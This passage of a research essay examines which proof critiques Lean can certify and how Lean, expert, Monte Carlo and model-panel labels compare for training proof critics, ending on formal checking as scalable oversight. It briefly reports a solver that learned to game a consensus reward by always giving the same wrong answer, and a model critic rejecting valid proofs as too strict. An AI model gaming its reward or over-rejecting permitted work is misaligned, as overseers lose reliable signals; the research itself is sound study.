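- **True steps without enough support.** If a step is true but the proof doesn't justify it, there is no counterexample to find. Unjustified assumptions are the most common error class in LeanPRM, and some of them are probably of this kind.
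- **Counterexamples that Lean can't confirm.** A function or a group can be a valid counterexample even if the prover fails to find the proof or Mathlib lacks a theorem that it needs.
- **Reasons with no formal version.** An objection that a definition differs from the textbook's, like three of GPT-5.2's, is a claim about a text.

Errors of the last three kinds would do limited harm in training. If no critique of a proof can earn the bonus, the critiques that find the error all get 0.5, so GRPO assigns them the same advantage and the critic learns nothing from that proof about giving correct reasons. The harm would come from the mix of errors across the training set, because a critic could become good at explaining errors that have counterexamples and stay as unreliable as before on the rest.

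A meta-verifier could cover the remaining cases, and certified counterexamples could be used to test it. Researchers could take critiques whose counterexamples Lean has confirmed, swap in values that Lean shows to be wrong, and measure how often the meta-verifier detects the error. This would estimate its accuracy independently, whereas the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is based on the meta-verifier's own scores.

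## Which correct critiques can no proof assistant confirm?

A counterexample can confirm that a step is false, but many sound objections are to true steps. A critic may object to the argument for a claim, to what the text means, or to how clearly it is written. A proof assistant has trouble confirming any of these objections, as well as those that someone could formalize if the library were larger or formalizing took less effort.

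### Objections to the argument

Suppose a proof of the earlier theorem about squares consists of one line, "Since x² = y², clearly |x| = |y|." A good critic would object that this only restates the theorem. But if a labeler translates the line into Lean, the result is the theorem itself, which Lean can prove, so the line gets the label "correct". The label appears to refute the critic, even though the critic never claimed that the line was false.

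Circular arguments cause the same problem. Suppose a proof says, "Suppose |x| ≠ |y|. Numbers with different absolute values have different squares, so x² ≠ y², a contradiction." The claim about squares restates the theorem, and Lean can prove it too. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) defines circular reasoning as using the conclusion, or an equivalent reformulation, as an explicit or hidden premise. A simple program can catch the explicit kind if the proof lists what each part relies on. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* requires such a list and forbids loops in it. Hidden circularity is harder to catch because any two theorems are logically equivalent, so testing for equivalence cannot distinguish a restatement of the goal from an unrelated true premise.

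A proof can also cite a result as strong as the one it is meant to prove. The Lean proof of the theorem about squares relies on a library lemma that a² = b² exactly when |a| = |b|. The formal proof is complete, but a student who handed it in would probably get no credit. Convention determines what a proof may cite. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tell models that they may use a theorem famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, and that citing an obscure research result earns zero.

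Kong and colleagues also had experts grade 888 model-written proofs, one of which has a serious gap even though its conclusion is true. The proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Its argument is that a shortest curve would have constant curvature and would therefore be a circle, so the circle is shortest. The experts marked the conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would also lead to the false conclusion that 1 is the largest positive integer, because if there were a largest positive integer n, n² could not exceed n, so n would have to be 1. A strong prover could still prove the claim about circles by another route, and a labeler who looked only at the claim would mark the step "correct".

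An objection to a proof can be certain even when nobody knows whether the result is true. *Pseudo-Formalization* includes a benchmark of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later reported errors. In one revision note, the author says that the proof of a lemma is wrong, that this affects the main result, and that it is now unknown whether the main result is true.

A program can confirm a gap if the proof states exactly what each step may use. In one task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a model fills in missing steps and cites equations for them, and a step counts as wrong if the cited equations do not justify it. In FoVer's logic puzzles, Z3 likewise rejects a conclusion that follows from the full list of facts but not from the ones cited. Ordinary prose rarely cites everything it uses, so nearly every step in a normal proof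 has a gap if the labeler allows only the cited facts, and no provable step has one if the labeler allows all known mathematics.

### Objections to meaning

*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a graph theory problem about the dual of a plane graph G (a graph drawn without crossings). The dual has a vertex for each face of G and an edge for each edge of G. A human expert gave half credit to proofs that did not state the assumption that G is connected.

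A graph G made of two separate triangles shows why the assumption that G is connected matters. It has 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces, counting the outside. Its dual therefore has 3 vertices and 6 edges, and Euler's formula gives the dual 5 faces. If G were connected, its dual would have as many faces as G has vertices, but here the dual has 5 faces and G has 6 vertices. Lean could check this count, but the expert's objection also requires that "plane graph" in this problem include disconnected graphs, which Lean could not check. In a course that considers only connected graphs, the same proof would be complete.

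Lean also can't confirm that a problem is ambiguous. It can show that a claim is true on one reading and false on another, but not that the text allows both readings. A Lean proof that two readings are equivalent can sometimes rule out an objection, though. Kong and colleagues describe a model that rejected a valid proof because it built the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones. Lean could confirm that both constructions give the same family.

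If a proof proves the wrong statement, a trusted formal version of the problem can expose the mistake. In another of Kong and colleagues' examples, a proof has to cover all x with |x| > M but covers only x > M, so it misses large negative numbers. Every step may be true, but Lean will still reject the proof if the formal goal is a faithful translation of the problem. Lean will accept it if the goal came from the proof's own restatement.

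#### Can a formal check certify meaning?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, trace this question to a debate in the journal *Communications of the ACM*. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. They argued that formal proofs about programs could not earn trust this way because they were too long and dull for anyone to read. In 1988 James Fetzer argued more specifically that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other and cannot show that a formal object matches what it is supposed to represent outside the formal system. For Fetzer, that was the behavior of a physical computer.

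Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's argument to mathematics. Suppose a formal statement S is meant to express an informal question Q. A machine can compare S only with another formal text, so someone must write a formal version of Q, S′. Someone must then decide whether S′ matches Q, which is the same problem as deciding whether S does. The process ends only when someone judges, without a formal proof, that a formal text means the same as Q.

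In August 2026, OpenAI released Lean files with ten mathematical results. The statements that a person has to read make up only about 0.26% of the code, but they contain 218 custom definitions, many for concepts that Mathlib already defines. One result is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about algebras built from groups. Mathematicians were still arguing about the result four weeks later.

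The Connes case is weaker support than it looks. Kallel and El Louadi say the argument is about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups that the proof constructs. But the theorem is that groups with certain properties exist. If the Lean definitions of those properties are standard, the kernel's acceptance of the proof establishes that such groups exist, whatever the lemmas were originally for. Critics can therefore dispute only the definitions.

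Success with proof assistants has answered part of the 1979 argument. A kernel can check a proof that nobody reads, and Kallel and El Louadi agree that this check is very reliable. Fetzer's point survives, but there are several replies to the conclusion that meaning must remain a bottleneck:

- The regress shows that somebody has to make an unproved judgment. It does not show that this must be a person, and models already make such judgments in most of the labeling pipelines.
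- People can check a definition once and reuse it many times. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist.
- Tests can expose a mismatch without ever certifying a match. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, an error term contains a constant that may depend on the packing of spheres, although the intended statement has one constant for all packings. A reader noticed this in 2017. Once somebody has spotted such a difference, both versions can be written in Lean and compared.
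- Prose has the same problem, since two mathematicians can read "plane graph" differently without noticing. A formal definition at least makes one reading explicit.

The first and third replies seem strong enough for training critics, because training labels have to be right most of the time and Fetzer's argument rules out only certainty. The argument does mean that an objection about meaning never gets the same kind of guarantee as a counterexample.

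### Objections that are too expensive to formalize

Some objections are precise enough for Lean, but nobody has built the necessary library. *Pseudo-Formalization* gives an example from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI attempts at problems from their own research. A proof about von Neumann algebras (certain algebras of operators) defined a "boundary piece" incorrectly. To confirm the objection formally, someone would have to add any surrounding theory that Mathlib lacks, write both the correct definition and the proof's version in Lean, and show that they differ. The referees also called the proof's definition imprecise, so it may have no single formal version to compare.

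*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* lists coverage and cost among the limits of formal verification. It also mistakenly argues that AI-written formal proofs only shift the problem, because a long one would require trusting the AI that wrote it. The kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it.

Only this kind of objection should become steadily easier to confirm as tools improve. An AI system can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so formalizing a single objection to a research paper now seems feasible. The cost still matters for training, which may need thousands of labels.

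### Objections to clarity and relevance

Suppose a proof of the theorem about squares includes the line "Note that x² ≥ 0" and never uses it. A critic could reasonably call the line irrelevant. Lean can partly confirm this, because a proof term records which facts the proof used. But the line might still help the reader, as an example or a reminder would, and the proof term doesn't show whether it does.

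A program can detect some faults of this kind exactly, such as the repeated deductions that Chi and Wang label as errors. PRM800K's "neutral" label seems to fit these deductions better, since the repeated step is valid.

A proof can also cite the wrong step without affecting the mathematics. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, step 5 cites step 4 for an equality that steps 2 and 3 established. A Lean translation that uses the right fact will compile, and the wrong reference will disappear. An undefined symbol may disappear too, because the translator has to choose a meaning for it before Lean can check anything.

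### How common is each kind?

Nobody seems to have sorted expert-marked errors by whether a proof assistant could confirm them. Kong and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate for two models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The columns headed "missed" count flawed proofs that the model accepted, by the type of error that experts had marked. The columns headed "written" count the model's own failed proofs. This table groups their detailed types:

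| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2 | Written by GPT-5.5 | Written by Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, circular or incomplete argument | 68 | 155 | 28 | 78 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 | 14 | 12 |
| False claim or wrong calculation | 20 | 47 | 36 | 65 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Misapplied theorem or other | 2 | 2 | 15 | 14 |
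| Total | 112 | 251 | 94 | 177 |

About 61% of the errors that each model missed are in the argument, while fewer than 20% are false claims. The two kinds are closer in number in the proofs the models wrote. The "false claim" row includes many attempts to disprove a true statement, which a Lean proof of that statement could expose.

The "missed" columns leave out errors that the models caught, so they probably overstate how common subtle gaps are. A trained model, not human experts, judged the proofs in the "written" columns. Lean could also confirm some of the errors in the top row. An unsupported leap may lead to a false claim, and a faithful translation of a proof with a missing case will not compile. Still, gaps seem to be a large share of what critics need to learn, and perhaps the largest share of what they now miss.

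In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human judges graded models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The most common problem was flawed logic, often unjustified steps. One of the better models, o3-mini, often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Later that year, *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer naive errors, such as "proving" a general claim from a few examples, than earlier models did. If crude errors disappear first, the errors that remain may be harder for Lean to confirm.

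Planted errors are a poor guide to these proportions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses a test set of 77 proofs, 27 of which contain a logical gap, the most common type of planted error. But the researchers chose gaps partly because they are easy to control and to spot right away. The natural gaps in Kong and colleagues' proofs were evidently harder to spot.

### When is a true step unjustified?

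Consider this short proof that 6 is the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every integer n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. This is clearly divisible by 6.
3. For n = 3, it equals 24. No integer above 6 divides 24, so 6 is the largest.

Step 3 is false, since 8, 12 and 24 all divide 24. Using n = 2 instead would fix it. Step 2 is true because among three consecutive integers one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, but the proof omits this reason. A mathematician would fill it in without noticing, while a teacher might consider it a large part of the exercise.

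Instructions to graders often assume a particular reader. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) asks whether a step would need more justification in a competition submission. Being too strict is a real problem for strong critics. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that Kong and colleagues' experts had accepted, and 94 of those rejections were too strict. For example, it might require a routine derivation that a specialist would leave out.

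The line between omissions that experts accept and those they count as errors is also hard to draw. Kong and colleagues' scoring counts a proof as incorrect if it has even one minor error, and a small missing justification can be a minor error, but leaving out a conventional step is acceptable. A critic has to learn which omissions the annotators considered conventional, and it can't learn this from theorems.

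#### A prover in place of the reader

A prover with limited resources might stand in for the reader. Let Γ be the facts established so far, L a library of background results, and B a limit on the search. A step has a gap for this reader if the prover cannot derive it from Γ and L within B. A small L and B would represent a beginner, and a larger L and B a specialist. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses a similar idea without requiring a formal prover, counting an answer as obscure if missing steps keep a reader from checking it within a fixed budget.

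A prover can fail on a step because the step is false or badly translated, so failure alone does not show that the step is "true but unjustified". A labeler could instead apply that label only when a weak prover fails and a strong one succeeds. The strong prover's success would show that the formal claim is true, and the weak prover's failure would suggest that it is not obvious.

This method would still go wrong in several ways:

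- **Lean finds different things hard.** It can check a long polynomial identity almost instantly, while a person needs a page of algebra. An appeal to symmetry that a person accepts at once may take a lot of work in Lean.
- **The library can contain the answer.** With the lemma that a² = b² exactly when |a| = |b|, even the weakest prover will accept "clearly |x| = |y|". Someone has to decide which lemmas to remove for each problem.
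- **The prover ignores the stated reason.** Suppose step 2 said that n³ − n is divisible by 6 "because it is even". The reason is bad, but a weak prover could still prove the claim by checking the six possible remainders of n.
- **Provers improve.** The same time limit represents a more expert reader every year, so the labeler would have to keep using an old prover.

The labeler would also have to choose the limits L and B by comparing the results with human judgments, so the definition of a gap would depend on opinion. The method could still be useful, because a few hundred human labels might be enough to set the limits for many thousands of steps.

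#### LeanPRM and ProcessBench disagree

Benchmarks and graders already follow different rules for true but unjustified steps. Their rules would probably treat the proof about n³ − n as follows:

| Source of the rule | First error in the proof |
|---|---|
| LeanPRM | Step 2 if its Lean line fails, otherwise step 3 |
| ProcessBench | Step 3, because the missing reason in step 2 does not affect validity |
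| Hard2Verify | Step 2 if the annotator considers it an unfounded leap, otherwise step 3 |
| QED-Nano's grading prompt | A "justification gap" at step 2 and a "critical error" at step 3 |

LeanPRM's labels do not consistently mark the first unjustified step, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they do. Each label depends on the Lean line, which can contain a full proof that the prose leaves out. If the model writes "clearly" in the prose and a working proof in Lean, the step passes unless the second model rejects it. A step that is well argued in prose may also be labeled an unjustified assumption because its Lean line fails.

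ProcessBench's rule is not perfectly clear either. Zheng and colleagues also list "unwarranted assumptions" as errors, without requiring that they affect the solution's validity. Each solution had up to five annotators, and about 30% of all solutions were discarded because no three annotators agreed on a label. In the hardest part of the benchmark, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the solutions that were eventually marked as flawed. Zheng and colleagues did not ask annotators for error types, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements were about justification.

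Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of LeanPRM's gap on ProcessBench to this difference in rules. They cite the rise in early flags during their longer training run, from 158 to 236 to 379. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions, so if the counts cover all of them, the share with an early flag rose from about 7% to 17%. They caution that the training data changed after the first checkpoint, so the trend does not isolate the cause.

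Two more facts cast doubt on the explanation based on different rules. First, the biggest jump, from 236 to 379 flags, took only 50 updates, on data the critic had already been training on for 750 updates. A critic slowly learning a stricter rule would probably change more gradually. Second, that data still included the formalization-side failures that the team later removed, most of which have sound steps labeled as errors. Some of the early flags could therefore be mistakes the critic learned from bad labels. To find out, mathematicians could read a sample of the 379 flags and sort them into false steps, true but unjustified steps, and sound steps. Only the true but unjustified steps would support the explanation.

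### What happens in training

Suppose every step of a proof is true and Lean accepts all of them, but step 3 has a serious gap. The stored label marks the whole proof as correct. Under LeanPRM's reward, a critic that accepts every step gets 1, and a critic that objects to step 3 gets 0. GRPO therefore discourages the good objection, and does so more strongly when the objection is rarer.

Counting every step that Lean fails to prove as an error rewards the critic for demanding more detail, even in proofs that a competent reader would accept. GPT-5.5 is already too strict in this way, and training on such labels would make a critic like it even stricter.

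Dropping the disputed proofs avoids both mistakes, but the critic then gets no training on gaps. If every error in the remaining data is a false claim, the critic can earn full reward by checking only whether each step is true. It may fail to flag a circular argument whose steps are all true. Developers would find this hard to notice if they also tested the critic only on errors that Lean can confirm.

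#### Abstention labels

A third answer, "undecided", would keep the proofs in the training set without forcing a verdict. If a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "undecided" scores t, a critic does best to answer "undecided" when its chance of being right is below t. With t = 0.6, it would do so only when it was less than 60% confident in either verdict.

This teaches the critic to report its own uncertainty, which is useful but different from reporting a gap. A critic can be certain that |x| = |y| and also certain that writing "clearly |x| = |y|" doesn't prove it. Human graders seem to rarely need the "undecided" option. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

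Separate labels for truth and support would work better. Lean can help decide whether a step is true, and a person or model can decide whether the text supports it. A proof from Lean would then not count against a critic who objects to a gap. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When the grader finds a justification gap, it explains the gap, assumes the step is true, and checks the rest of the proof.

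#### Human labels for what Lean cannot settle

Developers could also reserve human labelers for the cases that Lean cannot settle. They would need to include both acceptable omissions and real gaps in the labeled data, or the critic may learn to treat every such case as an error.

Kong and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a critic on expert annotations. They had chosen difficult proofs to annotate, and most turned out to be flawed. Adding more of these proofs raised the critic's rejection of flawed proofs from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered its acceptance of valid ones from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, and rejection of flawed ones fell only to 77.0%. The test had just 94 proofs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change in acceptance is large.

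#### Mixed training

Mixed training would combine Lean's labels for truth with human labels for support, but there would be far fewer human labels. LeanPRM has about 152,000 step labels, while Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 expert annotations, each covering a whole proof. Developers might have to repeat the human examples many times, and the critic could memorize them. It could also learn to recognize which source a proof came from and apply a different standard to each.

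Stating the standard in the prompt could help with that. *Pseudo-Formalization* already does this when it runs its critic. After the critic has checked each part of a proof, another model reads its objections and a description of how strict to be, then decides which objections count. A training set could do the same by labeling one proof for several readers, such as a competition grader and a specialist. The critic would then get credit for objecting to step 2 of the proof about n³ − n when the prompt asks for a competition standard, and for accepting that step when the reader is a specialist. No published experiment seems to compare this with abstention labels or with dropping the disputed cases.

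## Could labels from people or models do as well?

If people have to label the gaps and ambiguities that Lean can't settle, perhaps they could label everything else too, and so could models. These sources differ in cost, in the mistakes they make and in how difficult a proof they can handle.

### How much do experts agree?

Expert labels are slow to produce. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,300 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Labeling a proof step by step takes even longer. Hard2Verify's annotators needed about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to label LeanPRM's 152,005 steps.

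Experts also disagree, especially about where a proof goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of ProcessBench solutions on which no three annotators agreed, even though every annotator had doctoral-level training. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems but only 47.8% for the hardest Olympiad problems. For correct solutions, the rates were 95.9% and 80.1%. Annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which new research doesn't have.

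*LSR-Ben* (2026), a newer benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, had a discard rate of about 15%. It required only two of three annotators to agree, so the lower rate doesn't mean its labels are better.

Whole-proof verdicts are easier. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges graded 5,062 model-written proofs in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which makes p about 5%. The real error rate could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same mistake also agree.

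In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built the ProofBench dataset by having five experts grade 435 competition proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. A one-point difference can still change a proof's training label if only a 7 counts as correct, as in LeanPRM's tests.

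Experts now miss some errors that models find. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read 20 proofs that IMO-GradingBench's graders had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. They concluded that GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9, a minor error in 9, and no real error in 2. They were testing their own method, so independent mathematicians should repeat the review. Not every model does this well, since 18 of 20 such rejections by a small Qwen model were nonsense.

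### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labeling uses an answer key instead of a human reader. To label a step, a model finishes the solution N times from that point. The label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer a*:

y = (1/N) · Σ 1[aⱼ = a*],

where aⱼ is the answer that continuation j reaches. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines this "soft" label and also a "hard" one, which is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a* and 0 otherwise.

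A wrong step can get a high score. Suppose a problem states that x² = 9 and asks for |x|, and a solution begins "x² = 9, so x = 3". That step is wrong because x could be −3, but |3| is still the right answer, so most continuations will reach it. If seven out of eight do, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. On hard problems, a correct step can get a 0. If a model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from that step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time.

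In a check of 160 steps from grade-school problems, *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step. More continuations made them less accurate, probably because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to the right answer. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first error, in which each check halves the number of steps left to search. With eight continuations per check, a 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128.

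In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with judgments from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 860,000 solutions. The critic trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the model's judgments scored 46.5. The Monte Carlo critic did better on grade-school problems (74.0 to 60.9) but much worse on the hardest Olympiad problems (19.8 to 36.1). A critic trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 with fewer than a third as many examples, although those labels were for different solutions.

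Monte Carlo labeling doesn't work for open-ended proofs because they have no final answer to compare. Somebody would have to check whether each continuation is valid, which is what the critic is supposed to learn to do. Even when there is an answer key, matching it is weak evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, 51.8% of the solutions with the right final answer contained an error.

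### Asking a model sixteen times

*ScalePRM* needs no answer key because a model checks each solution repeatedly. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then checked every solution 16 times, marking each step correct or incorrect, and the majority decided the label. For training, the team randomly picked one of the checks that matched the majority on every step.

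The critic trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. It also scored slightly higher than the 66.4 of a critic whose labels came from a model that had seen the right answer. Seeing the answer can apparently make the labels worse, because the labeler tends to accept bad steps in solutions that end correctly and reject good steps in solutions that don't.

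The *ScalePRM* team also labeled 788 steps by hand. Single checks matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and majority votes matched on 89%. If 16 checks were independent and each was right 76% of the time, their majority would be correct almost 99% of the time, so most of the remaining errors are probably ones the model repeats on the same steps.

Consensus is riskier as a direct reward. When the team rewarded a solver for matching the most common of its own 16 answers, the solver improved at first, but its performance collapsed after 150 training steps because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

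### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Majority voting is a poor way to catch subtle errors, because a flaw that only three of ten readings find loses the vote. Huang and colleagues instead reject a proof if any reading finds an error, which they call pessimistic verification. They tested three versions:

- **Simple:** the model reads the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** the model gets the whole proof but examines one short block of lines at a time.
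- **Progressive:** the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With three rounds, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

The progressive version worked best. On IMO-GradingBench, a single reading by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones. Majority voting barely changed these results. With up to seven progressive checks, the model accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and rejected 81.6% of the flawed ones.

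Some of the proofs that lost acceptance may have contained real errors that the human graders missed. The 18.4% of flawed proofs that still pass are the bigger problem for labeling. If seven readings each missed a third of the flawed proofs independently, fewer than one in a thousand would pass all seven. The comparison is rough because the progressive checks are not seven full readings, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason for it. GPT-5-mini evidently can't detect some flaws, however many times it checks a proof. A critic trained on these labels would learn to accept proofs with those flaws.

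### Errors that judges share

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth using

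n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The judges' errors might also be less correlated on proofs.

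*QEDBENCH* found that four judge models from different companies all graded proofs more generously than experts did, by as much as 0.18 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the models' grades can't remove a bias they all share. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, three of four models were less accurate at grading their own proofs than other models' proofs, which is a problem for any pipeline where the same model writes and labels the proofs.

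Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that all four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM's benchmark. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect all four to mislabel the same proof about once at most. But the stored labels could also be wrong, as one seems to be for the 1985 Olympiad problem. Reading all 26 proofs would take experts about 20 hours at *QEDBENCH*'s rate, and would help show whether the models or the labels are wrong.

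### Are formal labels necessary?

The sources compare roughly as follows. Their noise figures come from different material, so they can't be ranked directly.

| Source | Cost | Measured noise | What it can label | Main limit on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About 45 minutes per university-level proof | Two judges agree on 90.4% of verdicts | Any fault a reader can notice | What experts can follow |
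| Monte Carlo | Several continuations per check | 86% of grade-school steps labeled correctly | Problems with a known answer | What the model can often finish |
| Repeated model checks | 16 checks per solution in *ScalePRM* | Majority matches human labels on 89% of steps | Any prose | Errors the model can recognize |
| LeanPRM | Two model calls and a Lean run per proof | A judge disputed 2% of "correct" labels and 43% of "incorrect" ones | Steps with a faithful formal version | What the model can write in Lean |

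There is a good case that formal labels are unnecessary. DeepSeekMath-V2's critic learned first from expert scores and later from model-generated labels. Training on human verdicts from *The Open Proof Corpus* raised an 8-billion-parameter critic's score on held-out proofs from 70.7% to 83.8%. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without that training, close to the rate at which two human judges agree. Commercial models also beat LeanPRM's critic on human-graded benchmarks, although they are much larger and may also have been trained on formal data.

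Model labels can also cover missing justifications, ambiguous wording and other faults that Lean can't confirm. LeanPRM itself relies on a model to decide which Lean failures are real errors. If the model's judgment is good enough for that, the model could perhaps label the prose directly.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that as provers improve, their pipeline can label harder proofs without needing experts who can follow those proofs. This is an advantage over human labels, but model judges are improving too.

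The best argument for formal labels is that they can expose errors that all the judges share. Suppose every available model wrongly accepted that equal squares imply equal numbers. Sixteen checks, nine judges and a pessimistic reading would all accept step 1 of the flawed proof. A critic trained on their labels would learn the same mistake and could pass it on when it labeled data for the next critic. Lean would still accept a proof that that implication is false.

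This argument supports only some of Lean's labels. A certified counterexample to a faithfully translated step doesn't depend on the judges' opinions about that step. LeanPRM's "incorrect" labels are less independent because they also rest on a model's judgment. A translator can also miss the same error the judges miss and turn the false step into a true statement. The system also has to look for the counterexample, and if it checks only suspicious steps, it may never examine an error that every model accepts.

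Using a smaller number of certified refutations to test and correct model judges therefore seems more promising than replacing the judges' labels altogether. Researchers could look for these refutations in randomly chosen steps as well as suspicious ones.

### An experiment to compare the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the right design when they gave the same solutions two kinds of labels, but neither kind was formal. FaithSieve (2026) also came close to the comparison needed here by testing Lean checks against majority voting, but it used a small model on simple reasoning tasks, and it used the checks to judge finished arguments rather than to train critics.

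A more direct experiment would take LeanPRM's 10,264 training proofs and label them in four ways:

- with LeanPRM's existing pipeline
- with one strong model that reads only the prose
- with a vote among models from several companies
- with the same vote, except where Lean has certified a refutation of a faithfully translated step

Researchers would then train the same base model on each set of labels, using the same recipe and several random seeds. The first two critics would provide the control missing from the LeanPRM study. Comparing the last two would show whether independent corrections add anything to a good panel.

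The critics would need two tests. One would use expert-graded proofs from models that contributed nothing to the training data. The other would use proofs with errors that the whole panel had missed. Some of these errors could come from Lean refutations, but others should be mistakes that people found in published proofs, so that the test doesn't favor the critic trained with Lean. If the corrected labels didn't improve results even on the second test, there would be little reason to produce them.

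Both tests would have to be fairly large. Hard2Verify has 200 proofs, and at 75% accuracy on that many, the standard error is about three points, so a modest but real difference between two critics could easily go unnoticed.

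## What does this offer for overseeing systems that outreason their overseers?

Proof assistants could help people oversee AI systems in three ways. First, a person could trust a long machine-checked proof after checking only its statement, as mathematicians already do with some proofs. Second, developers could train critics on proofs that are too hard for people to grade, though nobody has yet used labels from proof assistants to train a critic past the level of human graders. Third, those critics might stay reliable on arguments that no proof assistant can check, but there is little evidence about how they behave far from mathematics.

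### Checking the statement instead of the proof

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line. If both are in Lean, a person has to check only that line. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, calls this scalable oversight, because the person's work depends on the statement and not on the length of the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, shows how well this can work. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with a four-page note but no paper, so nobody could referee the argument in the usual way. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts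 had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the independent checker nanoda took less than half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so a model from the family that found the proof also operated the checking software, but this matters little because anyone can rerun the checks.

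Other statements take far more work. Xena describes two whose definitions are mostly missing from Mathlib:

| Theorem or conjecture | What a person has to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A short statement that experts had already vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

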